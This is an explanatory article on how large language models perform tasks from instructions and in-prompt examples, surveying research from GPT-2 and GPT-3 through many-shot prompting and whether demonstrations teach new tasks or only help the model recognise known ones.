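# Few-shot learning and instruction following in large language models, and what scaling studies show about generalisation across tasks

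## What does it mean for a language model to do a task from examples or instructions?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the start of a document, it calculates how probable each possible next piece of text is, adds one piece, and repeats the process. It can produce letters, summaries and working code this way. A user can often get the model to do a particular task, such as translating a sentence or sorting a complaint, by describing the task in the opening text or including a few completed examples there, without training the model for that task. Researchers began studying this ability in its own right around 2019 and 2020, and much of the work since then has been on how far it extends and how it changes as models grow.

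The pieces of text are *tokens*, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of GPT-2, a model that the company OpenAI built in 2019, had 50,257 of them. For a text with tokens s₁ to sₙ, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, write the probability of the whole as a product:

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

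Each factor is one *next-token prediction*, the probability of a token given everything before it. A neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps arranged in layers, computes these factors. The results depend on the network's *parameters*, or *weights*, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size, and GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters.

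Training compares the model's predictions with the tokens that come next in real text and adjusts the weights slightly to make those tokens more probable. The *loss* measures how bad the predictions are. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token, averaged over a text. If that probability were always 1 in 20, the loss would be ln 20, or about 3.0. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the loss, which is 20 in this example. A model that gave equal probability to 20 tokens, one of them the true next token, would have the same perplexity. Lower is better for both measures. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations in training, and it rises with the number of weights and the amount of text.

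*Pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, is next-token prediction on a huge and varied body of text. For leading models it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Fine-tuning* is further training of the pretrained model on examples chosen for a purpose. *Continued pretraining* is more next-token training on text from one field, such as medical journals. Developers of public chatbots also apply *instruction tuning*, fine-tuning on many tasks at once, each phrased as an instruction and paired with a good response. In recent years they have also built *reasoning models*, which write out long intermediate working before they answer. A *downstream task* is any task other than next-token prediction on which people test the finished model.

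### One task as three prompts

Suppose a firm that looks after pumps wants to sort its technicians' notes into three categories of its own. The *prompt* is the text that the firm gives the model to continue. A *zero-shot* prompt contains an instruction and no worked example:

```
Sort the maintenance note into one category.
WET: parts that touch the pumped liquid.
DRIVE: motor, gearbox, coupling, wiring.
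SITE: anything outside the pump itself.

Note: coupling worn, pmp shaking
Category:
```

The last line breaks off where the answer belongs, so a good next-token predictor should give most of the probability to one of the three labels, and most of that to DRIVE. A *one-shot* prompt adds one *demonstration*, a worked example with its answer:

```
Sort the maintenance note into one category.
WET: parts that touch the pumped liquid.
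DRIVE: motor, gearbox, coupling, wiring.
SITE: anything outside the pump itself.
```

Note: motor soaked, seal above it dripping
Category: WET

Note: coupling worn, pmp shaking
Category:
```

That demonstration carries a rule that the instruction lacks. The firm files a note under the cause of the fault, which here is the seal, even though the motor has taken the damage. A *three-shot* prompt has room for more such cases:

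```
Sort the maintenance note into one category.
WET: parts that touch the pumped liquid.
DRIVE: motor, gearbox, coupling, wiring.
SITE: anything outside the pump itself.

Note: motor soaked, seal above it dripping
Category: WET

Note: trips after 10 min, windings hot
Category: DRIVE

Note: pipe bracket loose, pmp shaking
Category: SITE

Note: coupling worn, pmp shaking
Category:
```

A *few-shot* prompt contains anywhere from a few demonstrations to several dozen, and a *many-shot* prompt contains hundreds or thousands. The model's *context window*, the number of tokens it can process at once, limits how many will fit. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 paper, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) typically used 10 to 100 demonstrations because that was how many fitted into 2,048 tokens. They used the term *in-context learning* for when a model does a task better because of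 what is in the prompt, without any change to its weights.

### Changing the prompt or changing the weights

To fine-tune a model for the same job, the firm would first need notes that its staff had already sorted, probably thousands of them. A training program would compute the loss on the correct category for each note and adjust the model's weights to reduce it. Afterwards, the prompt could contain only the note, since the new weights would encode the firm's filing rules.

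The three-shot prompt does not change the model. If the firm deletes the demonstrations, their effect is gone, and if it changes a filing rule, someone edits a line of text. However, the instruction and demonstrations take up space in every prompt, and small choices of wording can matter. *Prompting* suits quick deployment and mixed workloads, but *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of language models for computer logs, describes it as sensitive to the prompt's quality and to the choice of what goes into it. Both prompting and fine-tuning remain in use, though an earlier review, *System Log Parsing with Large Language Models* (2025), reports that fine-tuning generally gives better results where labelled logs exist.

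### How a benchmark is scored

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test questions with agreed answers and a rule for scoring. The simplest kind is multiple choice. For example, the Children's Book Test removes a word from a sentence and offers ten candidates to replace it. Radford and colleagues had GPT-2 compute the probability of each candidate together with the rest of the sentence, and counted the most probable one as its answer. Blind guessing would score 10% on this test, which is called the *chance level*. GPT-2 scored 93.3% on common nouns. In the Winograd Schema Challenge, the model must decide which of two things a pronoun refers to, so the chance level is 50%. GPT-2 scored 70.7%, which is only about two fifths of the way from chance to a perfect score.

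The right floor is sometimes higher than the score from equal guessing. If seven in ten of the firm's notes belonged under DRIVE, a program that always printed DRIVE would score 70% without reading anything. *Large Language Models for Failure Mode Classification* (Stewart, Hodkiewicz and Li, 2023) reports a real example, in which GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT, sorted phrases from maintenance work orders, such as "too hot" and "leaking fluid", into 22 standard failure codes. The study used 502 labelled phrases for training and 62 for testing.

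Their measure was F1, which combines precision and recall. *Precision* (P) is the share of phrases given a code that belong under it, and *recall* (R) is the share of phrases belonging under a code that were given it. The formula is F1 = 2PR / (P + R). When every phrase gets exactly one code and the counts are pooled across codes, F1 equals the share of correct answers. The first two rows below follow from the number of codes and from the make-up of the test set; the others are the results of Stewart and colleagues.

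| Method | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Blind guess among 22 codes | 0.05 |
| Always the commonest code | 0.27 |
| GPT-3.5 with instruction and list of codes | 0.46 |
| Small classifier trained on the 502 phrases | 0.60 |
| GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on the 502 phrases | 0.81 |

The prompted model beat both floors but lost to a classifier small enough to train on a desktop computer. It lost by about nine answers out of 62, and some of that gap may be luck. The gap between prompting and fine-tuning is about 22 answers, which is too many for luck. Most of it comes from one code, "Minor in-service problems", which covered 17 of the 62 phrases. On that code the prompted model had an F1 of 0.11 and the fine-tuned model 1.00. The boundaries of such a category seem hard to guess from its name. The results were nearly identical when Stewart and colleagues replaced the list of codes with example pairs, although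 examples might have been expected to help. GPT-3.5 is an old model, so the size of these gaps is weak evidence about current models.

Free-text answers need other scoring rules. *Exact match* accepts only answers identical to the key. BLEU and ROUGE count the words and short word sequences that an answer shares with a reference text. *Predicting Maintenance Actions from Historical Logs using Domain-Specific LLMs* (Kumar, Farahat and Gupta, 2025) used such measures to score the repairs a model suggested for aircraft logbook entries like "#2 & #4 cyl rocker cover gasket are leaking". Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, scored 4.5 out of 100 on BLEU with no demonstrations and 5.3 with five, and fine-tuning raised its score by up to 89%. The scores are low partly because a sensible repair scores poorly if its wording differs from the reference.

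The scoring rule alone can change a result considerably. In the LAMBADA test, a model must supply the last word of a passage. GPT-2 got 52.7% of these words right. Many of its errors were reasonable continuations that could not end a sentence. When Radford and colleagues filtered very common words such as "the" from its predictions, the score rose to 63.2% with the same weights.

The reference labels used for scoring can also be unreliable. In *A Comparative Benchmark of Large Language Models for Labelling Wind Turbine Maintenance Logs*, Malyi, Shek and colleagues (2025) describe a case in which two expert organisations labelled the same turbine records and derived failure rates that differed by more than 300% for some subsystems. Partly for that reason, Malyi and colleagues scored their models by agreement with the labels of one strong model, GPT-5. GPT-5's own F1 is therefore 1.00 by definition,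 and the smaller GPT-5 Mini's 0.74 measures how closely it agrees with GPT-5, which may differ from how accurate it is.

### One dataset per task, and the hint from GPT-2

Before 2020, a new task normally required a new labelled dataset. For some years researchers had fed pretrained word vectors, lists of numbers that stand for words, into networks designed for one task each. By 2018 they could fine-tune a single pretrained network for one task after another, but each task still needed its own labelled data. Radford and colleagues described the systems of the time as "narrow experts rather than competent generalists". Brown and colleagues wrote that each task usually required thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, which ruled out many useful tasks. They also warned that a large model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset may learn accidental patterns that hold only in that dataset.

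Their alternative started from the observation that ordinary text contains many worked examples of tasks. One web page in GPT-2's training data contained "Je ne suis pas un imbecile [I'm not a fool]". To predict the English in the brackets well, a model must in effect translate the French. Radford and colleagues conjectured that a large enough model would learn many tasks this way, because doing them improves its predictions. They pretrained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages and then tried to get it to do the tasks by prompting it.

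To get summaries from GPT-2, Radford and colleagues added "TL;DR:", internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read", after a news article. The average ROUGE score was 21.4, barely above the 21.0 for three random sentences from the article. Without the prompt it fell to 15.0, so those six characters were enough to change what the model did. For translation, they wrote pairs of the form "english sentence = french sentence" and left the last one incomplete. From French into English, GPT-2 scored 11.5 on BLEU, against 33.5 for the best system that had also learned without translated pairs. Its training data contained only about 10 megabytes of French because Radford and colleagues had removed non-English pages. On questions about a passage, GPT-2 reached an F1 of 55, matching or beating three of four systems trained on more than 127,000 question–answer pairs, while humans score 89. On factual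 questions without any source text, it got 4.1% exactly right, compared with 30 to 50% for systems that could search documents.

None of this was of practical use, as Radford and colleagues acknowledged. It was a hint because scores tended to rise with size across the four models they trained, which had from 117 million to 1.5 billion weights. The largest correctly answered 5.3 times as many factual questions as the smallest, which did no better than a program that always gave the most common answer for each type of question ("who", "what" or "where"). GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, tested whether scores would keep rising.

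OpenAI's announcement *Better language models and their implications* (2019) used "zero-shot" for any test of a model that had not been trained on the task's own data. The translation prompts, which included example pairs, would now count as few-shot.

### New examples, new tasks, new fields

*Generalisation* means success on cases that differ from those in training, and cases can differ in several ways. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) sorts more than 400 papers on language models by the kind of difference tested, and three kinds matter most here.

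The least demanding form is generalisation to *new examples of a known task*. The pump firm trains a model on most of its sorted notes, chosen at random, and tests it on the rest. This random split was the standard test for decades, and models improved on it quickly. On GLUE, a popular set of language tasks, scores rose from between 60 and 70 to above 90 in less than a year. Hupkes and colleagues list many studies in which models that scored very well on such tests failed when the wording, source or subject of the test material changed.

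Generalisation to *a new task* means that the model, without training for it, ranks the same notes by urgency or drafts a parts order from them. Researchers test this with *held-out tasks*, which they deliberately keep out of the training data. Generalisation to *a new field* keeps the task and changes the material, for instance from pump notes to notes on hospital equipment or aircraft. A field has no sharp definition, but moving to a new one can be difficult for a model. *System Log Parsing with Large Language Models* cites fine-tuned models that did well on the kinds of log in their training data but struggled with unfamiliar ones.

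These distinctions are hard to apply to a prompted model. The pump firm knows which notes it used for fine-tuning, but hardly anyone outside the developer knows what was in the pretraining text. A task that is new to the user may have appeared in that text many times. Hupkes and colleagues found few studies that examined how the pretraining text relates to the test questions.

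## How much do examples in the prompt help?

In 2020 Brown and colleagues trained eight models to measure how much examples in the prompt help. The models ranged from 125 million parameters to 175 billion for GPT-3, and each was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. The researchers ran each model on more than two dozen existing tests and several new ones, with no examples, with one, and with as many as fit in the prompt or worked best, typically 10 to 100. They usually drew the examples at random from each test's own training set.

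### What GPT-3 could do with examples

On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 demonstrations per task. BERT-Large, a 2018 model about five hundred times smaller, averaged 69.0 after fine-tuning on about 125,000 labelled examples, and the best fine-tuned system averaged 89.0. GPT-3 needed fewer than eight demonstrations per task to overtake BERT-Large, so a short prompt could replace a large training set where a middling score was enough. The saving in data is somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because Brown and colleagues drew a fresh set of 32 demonstrations for every question in six of the eight tasks. A user with only 32 labelled examples would have to reuse them for every question, and the result would depend more on which examples they had.

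Scores also varied widely around the average. On COPA, where a model picks the likelier cause or effect of an event, GPT-3 scored 92.0, close to the record of 94.8. On WiC, where it decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4, which is chance level, and several rewordings of the prompt did not help. ANLI, where a model judges whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, was nearly as hard. The seven smaller models stayed at the chance level of about 33% even with demonstrations, while GPT-3 closed almost half the distance between chance and the best system on one of the test's three rounds. Brown and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 was weak at comparing two short pieces of text.

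On other tests the value of examples ranged from nothing to most of the score:

| Test | No example | One | Several | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| English to Romanian (BLEU) | 14.1 | 20.6 | 21.0 | 38.5 |
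| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| Winograd (pronouns) | 88.3 | 89.7 | 88.6 | 90.1 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 51.4 | 53.2 | 51.5 | 78.5 |
| Removing stray symbols from a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 | none |

On TriviaQA, GPT-3 used only its weights and the prompt, yet it beat a fine-tuned system that could search 21 million documents. In translation from French into English, a single demonstration raised its score by 12.5 BLEU points, more than GPT-2's entire score of 11.5. Its score for translation into Romanian was only 21, even with 64 example sentence pairs. English made up 93% of GPT-3's training text, and Brown and colleagues suspected that its token vocabulary, built for English, was part of the reason for the low score. Examples made no clear difference on the Winograd questions, some of which had appeared in the training text.

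Arithmetic accuracy depended more on model size than on examples. With demonstrations, the 13-billion-parameter model solved two-digit additions and subtractions about half the time and every other kind of problem less than 10% of the time. GPT-3 scored 100% on two-digit addition, 80.2% on three-digit addition and 94.2% on three-digit subtraction, but only about 25% on four-digit problems. Even without demonstrations, it did better than any smaller model with them. Researchers later called such abrupt jumps *emergence*.

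### Why the gap grew with size

Average zero-shot scores across 42 tests rose steadily with model size, and few-shot scores rose faster. Brown and colleagues suggested that larger models may be better at learning from a prompt, but warned against treating the average as a rigorous measure.

The gap between scores with and without demonstrations can also grow for other reasons. On a test like ANLI, the smaller models score at chance either way because the task is too hard for them, so the absence of a gap doesn't show how well they use a prompt on tasks they can do. Training compute also increased with model size, because all eight models were trained on the same amount of text.

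LAMBADA poses a different problem, because nothing in a zero-shot prompt tells the model that the missing text is exactly one word. GPT-2 had already lost points for this reason. Brown and colleagues rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank questions and put several solved ones first. The smallest model's accuracy fell by almost 20 points, while GPT-3's rose by about 10. Every model did worse with one solved question than with none, perhaps because one example is not enough to establish the pattern. The gap between few-shot and zero-shot accuracy did widen with model size here, but GPT-3 had mainly picked up the form of the answer, since it could already supply the right word three times out of four without examples.

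WebQuestions may be a similar case. GPT-3's score on it nearly tripled with examples, and Brown and colleagues thought its questions, or the style of its answers, might be unlike GPT-3's training text. Answer format less easily explains the gain on the symbol-removal task in the last row of the table, where larger models also gained more from each added example.

If unclear prompts cause much of the gap, it should be smaller in models that understand instructions better, whatever their size. GPT-3 was not trained to follow instructions, but later models were, and the gap is smaller in some of them.

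### From dozens of examples to thousands

Some models now accept a million tokens, compared with 2,048 for GPT-3. In 2024, Agarwal and colleagues began filling long prompts with hundreds of examples (*Many-Shot In-Context Learning*). According to *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (Salim, Carlin and colleagues, 2026), this brought strong gains across tasks, including translation for languages with little available text, and matched fine-tuned or specialised systems on some tasks. The longest prompt did not always give the best result.

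Salim and colleagues then tested the method with much longer prompts for Javanese and Sundanese. They used two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, both built for million-token prompts, and repeatedly doubled the amount of example text from 128 tokens to about a million. Translation quality rose at first and levelled off after roughly 16,000 to 66,000 tokens, which is 8 to 32 times GPT-3's window but a small part of what these models accept. Quality then fell somewhere in the second half of the window. One of the models, Qwen2.5, sometimes did no better than with no examples at all, and its answers grew abnormally long. Gains before the decline were modest. On scales from 0 to 1, they averaged about 0.04 on ChrF++, which measures overlap with a reference translation, and 0.05 to 0.06 on COMET, a learned quality score.

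Salim and colleagues found that general instructions with answers, written entirely in Javanese or Sundanese, also helped about as much as at least one of the two kinds of translated sentence pairs. Raw web text in the same languages helped least. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from seeing more of the language, clearly laid out, rather than from seeing the task done.

*Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar curve in mathematics. Accuracy in four small open models rose, peaked and then fell as the number of examples grew. In two models with longer context windows, it dropped sharply beyond 900 examples. Hu and colleagues also compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same kind of problem. Three examples in the prompt worked as well as fine-tuning on 5,000. With more data, fine-tuning kept improving while prompting got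 worse.

One might conclude that the later examples have nothing left to teach. For tables of numbers, at least, that is wrong. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MachineLearningLM*, tested models on 32 sets of tabular data from fields such as finance, biology and healthcare. Each demonstration was a row of values with a category label, and the model had to label new rows. The table gives the percentage correct as the number of labelled rows grows:

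| Method | 8 rows | 64 rows | 512 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 57.0 | 59.6 | 58.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 57.8 | 60.4 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 |
| MachineLearningLM | 58.4 | 70.0 | 75.3 |
| Random forest | 59.1 | 71.4 | 77.7 |
| TabICL | 57.4 | 72.6 | 80.9 |

A random forest is a standard statistical method that combines the votes of many decision trees. It gained almost 19 points when the number of training rows rose from 8 to 512, so the extra rows clearly contained useful information. With the same increase in rows, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini gained 1.8 points and GPT-5-mini gained 4.7.

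MachineLearningLM is Qwen2.5-7B after continued pretraining on about three million artificial tables. To make a table, a program generates a network of variables, each of which depends on some of the others plus random noise. It turns one variable into 2 to 10 classes, which serve as labels, and prints up to 1,024 labelled rows followed by 50 unlabelled ones. The model learns to fill in the missing labels by ordinary next-token prediction. Training directly on these tables can fail because many are too noisy to learn from, so for roughly the first million tables, Dong and colleagues kept only the unlabelled rows whose labels a random forest had predicted correctly.

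This training included none of the real test data. The resulting model still came within a few points of the random forest and kept its general abilities, scoring 75.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. So where the gains level off depends partly on how a model was trained, not only on what the examples contain. TabICL, a model built only for tables, did better still. The comparison is a little unfair to the general models, because Dong and colleagues removed the column names. With a heading such as "blood pressure", a general model could have used what it already knew.

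With long prompts, the choice of examples also affects cost. A provider can store the computation for a fixed block of examples and reuse it for every question, but loses most of that saving if the examples change each time. Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash with up to 200 examples. In sorting questions into 50 types, choosing the examples most similar to the question brought nearly all its benefit within the first 50, while randomly chosen examples kept adding accuracy up to 200. Combining 20 similar examples with a large fixed block matched or beat the best method in their tests, at as little as a tenth of the cost.

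Choosing a fixed set of examples more carefully still helps somewhat. In *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) chose examples whose average training signal, measured on a small model, was closest to that of the whole training set. With 4 to 128 examples, this beat random choice by about 4% on two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, and by about 2% on five closed models.

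### When examples only fix the format

For several years, the standard prompt for mathematics contained a few problems solved step by step, a method called *few-shot chain-of-thought*. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether it still helped models such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. The examples at first appeared to help, because models scored higher with them than without them on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

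The scoring program caused the lower zero-shot scores. The prompt included an instruction to put the final answer in a marked box, but common scoring programs took the last number in the output, so they marked some correct answers wrong. These were mostly answers to zero-shot prompts, because examples led models to end with a plain statement of the answer. When Cheng and colleagues changed the program to read the box, zero-shot scores rose above all the others. Before that correction, even examples with the question and solution blanked out had recovered part of the lost score, as long as the phrase "So the answer is" remained.

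With the scoring fixed, eight worked examples rarely beat none on GSM8K or the harder MATH set. Cheng and colleagues tried seven ways of choosing the examples and varied the number of them, and the occasional gains on GSM8K were around 0.2 points. Examples with solutions written by stronger models did a little better but seldom beat the zero-shot score. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" made almost no difference.

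Older and weaker models, including Llama 2 7B, the first Qwen-7B and Llama 3.2 1B, did gain from examples. The examples seem to have supplied steps that those models could not produce on their own. The trend of 2020 did not continue across these models. The benefit of examples shrank as ability rose, probably because the stronger models had already learned in training to work through a problem when told to.

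### When examples make a model worse

Some developers of reasoning models advise against few-shot prompts. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind R1, reported that such prompts can lower R1's scores. One possible explanation was that the usual examples, written for weaker models, were worse than what R1 could produce itself. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Harm to Help* by using long, high-quality solutions from R1 as the examples. For each question, they retrieved the most similar solved problems from a collection of 114,000. They tested five models with up to 32 billion parameters, two of which had been trained on R1's solutions.

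Adding examples to the prompt lowered accuracy in all five models, and each additional example lowered it further. On AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy fell by 1 to 5% with one example and 4 to 8% with three. The AIME figures are rough because the contest has only 30 problems, but accuracy fell in every case.

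Wang and colleagues traced the errors to two causes. Sometimes the model treated a similar problem as identical. One example used the digits 1 to 8 to form two four-digit numbers as close together as possible, and its solution split the digits into two groups with sums near 18. The target problem used the same digits but was about divisibility by 22. The model reused the grouping, although divisibility by 22 requires a different method. At other times the model failed to adapt a useful method. One example listed all pairs of neighbours to rule some of them out. In the target problem, no occupied chair could have an occupied chair on both sides. Listing the neighbours would have helped, but the model took the rule to be that no two neighbouring chairs could be occupied.

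The effect varies a good deal between models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, compared a plain instruction to work step by step with a prompt that contained three successful worked solutions, chosen at random. They ran each test five times on three small open models. The first number in each cell is the score without examples and the second the score with them:

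| Task | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 83.2 → 79.8 | 67.7 → 77.9 | 87.5 → 68.1 |
| Finding a name in a long list (MiddleMatch) | 31.3 → 46.1 | 79.3 → 80.5 | 62.0 → 49.5 |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 38.0 → 37.6 | 33.8 → 32.6 | 23.1 → 27.1 |
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 32.4 → 30.5 | 39.8 → 34.6 | 28.5 → 26.5 |
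| Operating simulated apps (AppWorld) | 21.6 → 23.1 | 25.2 → 26.7 | 26.4 → 28.5 |

Adding examples to the prompt raised seven of the fifteen scores and lowered eight. On the same mathematics problems, Gemma's score rose by 10 points and Ministral's fell by 19. Format may explain much of Gemma's gain. Gemma often failed to put its answer in the required box, and automatically rewritten prompts that stressed this rule also raised its score. Zhang and colleagues established the link between format and score for the rewritten prompts, but did not check it for the worked solutions used as examples.

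### What separates the helpful cases

Examples can still help current models when the task is unfamiliar. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) used a puzzle in which each position on a hidden grid is named after a fruit. The prompt lists the fruits that a random walk of 48 to 80 steps passes through. It then gives a few pairs of fruits that are two steps apart in one direction, and the model must apply the same move to a new fruit. Earlier work found that both open and closed models fail at this. Matsutani and colleagues put up to 32 solved puzzles before the question, each with its fruits in different places so that the model could not copy an answer.

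Matsutani and colleagues found that adding solved puzzles to the prompt made three Qwen3 models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, more accurate on every grid they tried, though later examples helped less. Solved puzzles on a grid of a different shape also helped. Measurements inside the models suggest that they worked out the grid's layout equally well without any examples. The examples made them use that layout more when they answered. Some of the gain came from shortcuts such as ruling out candidates. The researchers also found improvements in predicting legal moves in the board game Othello, in choosing actions on websites, and in ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with coloured grids. For ARC-AGI they counted correct cells because complete solutions were too rare, although copying the input grid gets more than half the cells right.

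The instruction leaves out more in this puzzle than in GSM8K. The models in Cheng's tests could already solve word problems, so an example could add little except the form of the answer. But nobody can guess from general knowledge what to do with an unlabelled walk through a list of fruits, or that the pump firm's rule is to put a note under the cause of the fault. In both cases, the model can get this information only from an example or from a rule written into the instruction.

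How much a model can write before answering probably matters too. In the fruit puzzle, the testing program immediately took the most probable fruit as the answer, so the model could not write out any reasoning first. A reasoning model can use thousands of tokens to find its own method, and a solution given in the prompt may interfere with that. This is an inference from different models on different tasks, and o3-mini's flat scores on the tables show that long working does not always have this effect.

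Examples that resemble the question can help or hurt, depending on what the model has to produce. When Gemini sorted questions into types, the most similar examples were the most useful, because similarly worded questions often belong to the same type, so copying the label gives the right answer. In contest mathematics, two problems with nearly the same wording can need different solutions, in which case copying a step from the example leads to a wrong answer.

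How a model uses the example can also change the result. Wang and colleagues had models write down how the solved problem differed from the new one, and then which techniques carried over. The models solved the new problem from those notes, with the original solution removed from the prompt. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model without built-in reasoning training, scored 48% on AIME 2025 this way, compared with 34% when it answered directly.

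## Does the model learn the task from the examples, or recognise one it already knows?

Demonstrations can raise a model's score in two ways. They may teach it a new rule, such as the pump firm's practice of filing a note under the cause of the fault, or they may only indicate which familiar task the user wants, as "TL;DR:" did for GPT-2. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) call the first *task learning* and the second *task recognition*.

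A model that only recognises tasks uses the demonstrations to tell what the inputs look like and which labels are possible. The connection between inputs and labels comes from pretraining, so shuffling the labels among the inputs would not change its prediction, whereas a model that learns the task depends on which label is paired with which input. The difference matters to the pump firm because a model that had only recognised "sort by damaged part" would keep filing the soaked motor under DRIVE, however many demonstrations had the label WET.

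Researchers separate the two by tampering with the labels. Suppose the task is to mark film reviews as positive or negative, and the new review is favourable:

| Labels in the demonstrations | Answer from recognition alone | Answer from learning alone |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | positive |
| Random | positive | either, by chance |
| Flipped (good reviews marked "negative") | positive | negative |
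| Meaningless (good reviews marked "bar", bad ones "foo") | either, by chance | bar |

### What happens when the labels are wrong

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in demonstrations with random ones on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, using 16 demonstrations in each prompt. Scores fell by only 0 to 5 points. Labels that were always wrong preserved 92% to 100% of the benefit of demonstrations in three of the four cases they examined. In the fourth, the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J on classification, performance dropped by nearly 10%.

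Other changes to the demonstrations lowered scores more. When Min and colleagues replaced the inputs with sentences from an unrelated collection, most scores fell by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. The demonstrations evidently helped by indicating what kind of text and answers the task involved, as task recognition predicts.

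The result is weaker than it looks, because several of the models did no better than guessing on many of the classification datasets even with correct labels, so changing the labels could hardly lower their scores. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) avoids this problem by setting aside the cases in which correct labels gave no advantage over guessing. In the remaining cases, flipping the labels usually made predictions significantly worse for the two families of open models it tested, LLaMA and Falcon.

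*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested models of different sizes on demonstrations with flipped labels. The answer key was left unchanged, so a model that followed the demonstrations would score below 50%. With every label flipped, text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models hardly changed their answers. The GPT-3 models fell no lower than about chance, perhaps because the flipped labels stopped them from using what they already knew without teaching them the reversed labelling.

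Lu and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters scored near chance, while the one with 540 billion scored well above it.

Lu and colleagues concluded that models gain the ability to override pretrained associations as they get larger. The PaLM models are the best evidence for this, since they had the same training data and differed only in size. The comparison between model families is less convincing, because OpenAI had not published the size of text-davinci-002, and the study counted GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, as a small model because it behaved like one. Training also makes a difference. Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned version of PaLM, was better than PaLM at learning meaningless labels but worse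 at following flipped ones. When the labels in the examples were flipped, Flan-PaLM's accuracy against the original labels never fell below chance, whereas PaLM's fell as low as 31%.

Pan and colleagues measured both recognition and learning on 16 classification datasets and three families of models. To measure recognition, they gave the demonstrations random labels. Accuracy on this test stayed roughly flat as models grew and as demonstrations were added. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, scored about 10 points above guessing after eight demonstrations. To measure learning, they used numbers as labels and randomly reassigned the numbers to classes for each prompt, because models tended to associate even "0" with "negative". Extra demonstrations helped large models much more than small ones on this test. With 16 demonstrations, GPT-3 and the 66-billion-parameter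 OPT model did as well with arbitrary numbers as with the correct words.

So GPT-3 could learn to map inputs to meaningless labels, but it could not adopt a mapping that swapped meaningful ones. Words such as "positive" already have a meaning from pretraining, which the demonstrations have to outweigh. In these models, recognition was possible at every size while learning improved with size, which may explain part of GPT-3's widening few-shot gap. Learning improved less with size on harder tasks, such as judging whether one statement follows from another, than it did on sentiment.

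Recognition and learning may also interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, measured both during pretraining and found that they compete. Models with stronger competition were worse at in-context learning.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that meaningless labels do not guarantee that the task is new to the model. The model might use the examples to link "1" with favourable reviews and then rely on what it learned about sentiment in training, which would be a more elaborate form of task recognition.

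### Weighing candidate tasks

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) describes recognition mathematically. It assumes that each pretraining document has a hidden *concept* that governs what follows what. A short biography, for example, usually goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict such text well, a model must infer the concept from the opening words. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", the same inference leads the model to predict "Polish", even though hardly any real document jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi".

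If the possible concepts are separate tasks, the prediction is an average over them:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

The sum runs over all candidate tasks. By Bayes' rule, each task's weight, p(task | prompt), is proportional to p(prompt | task) × p(task). The *prior*, p(task), reflects how common the task was in pretraining, and p(prompt | task) measures how well the task explains the demonstrations.

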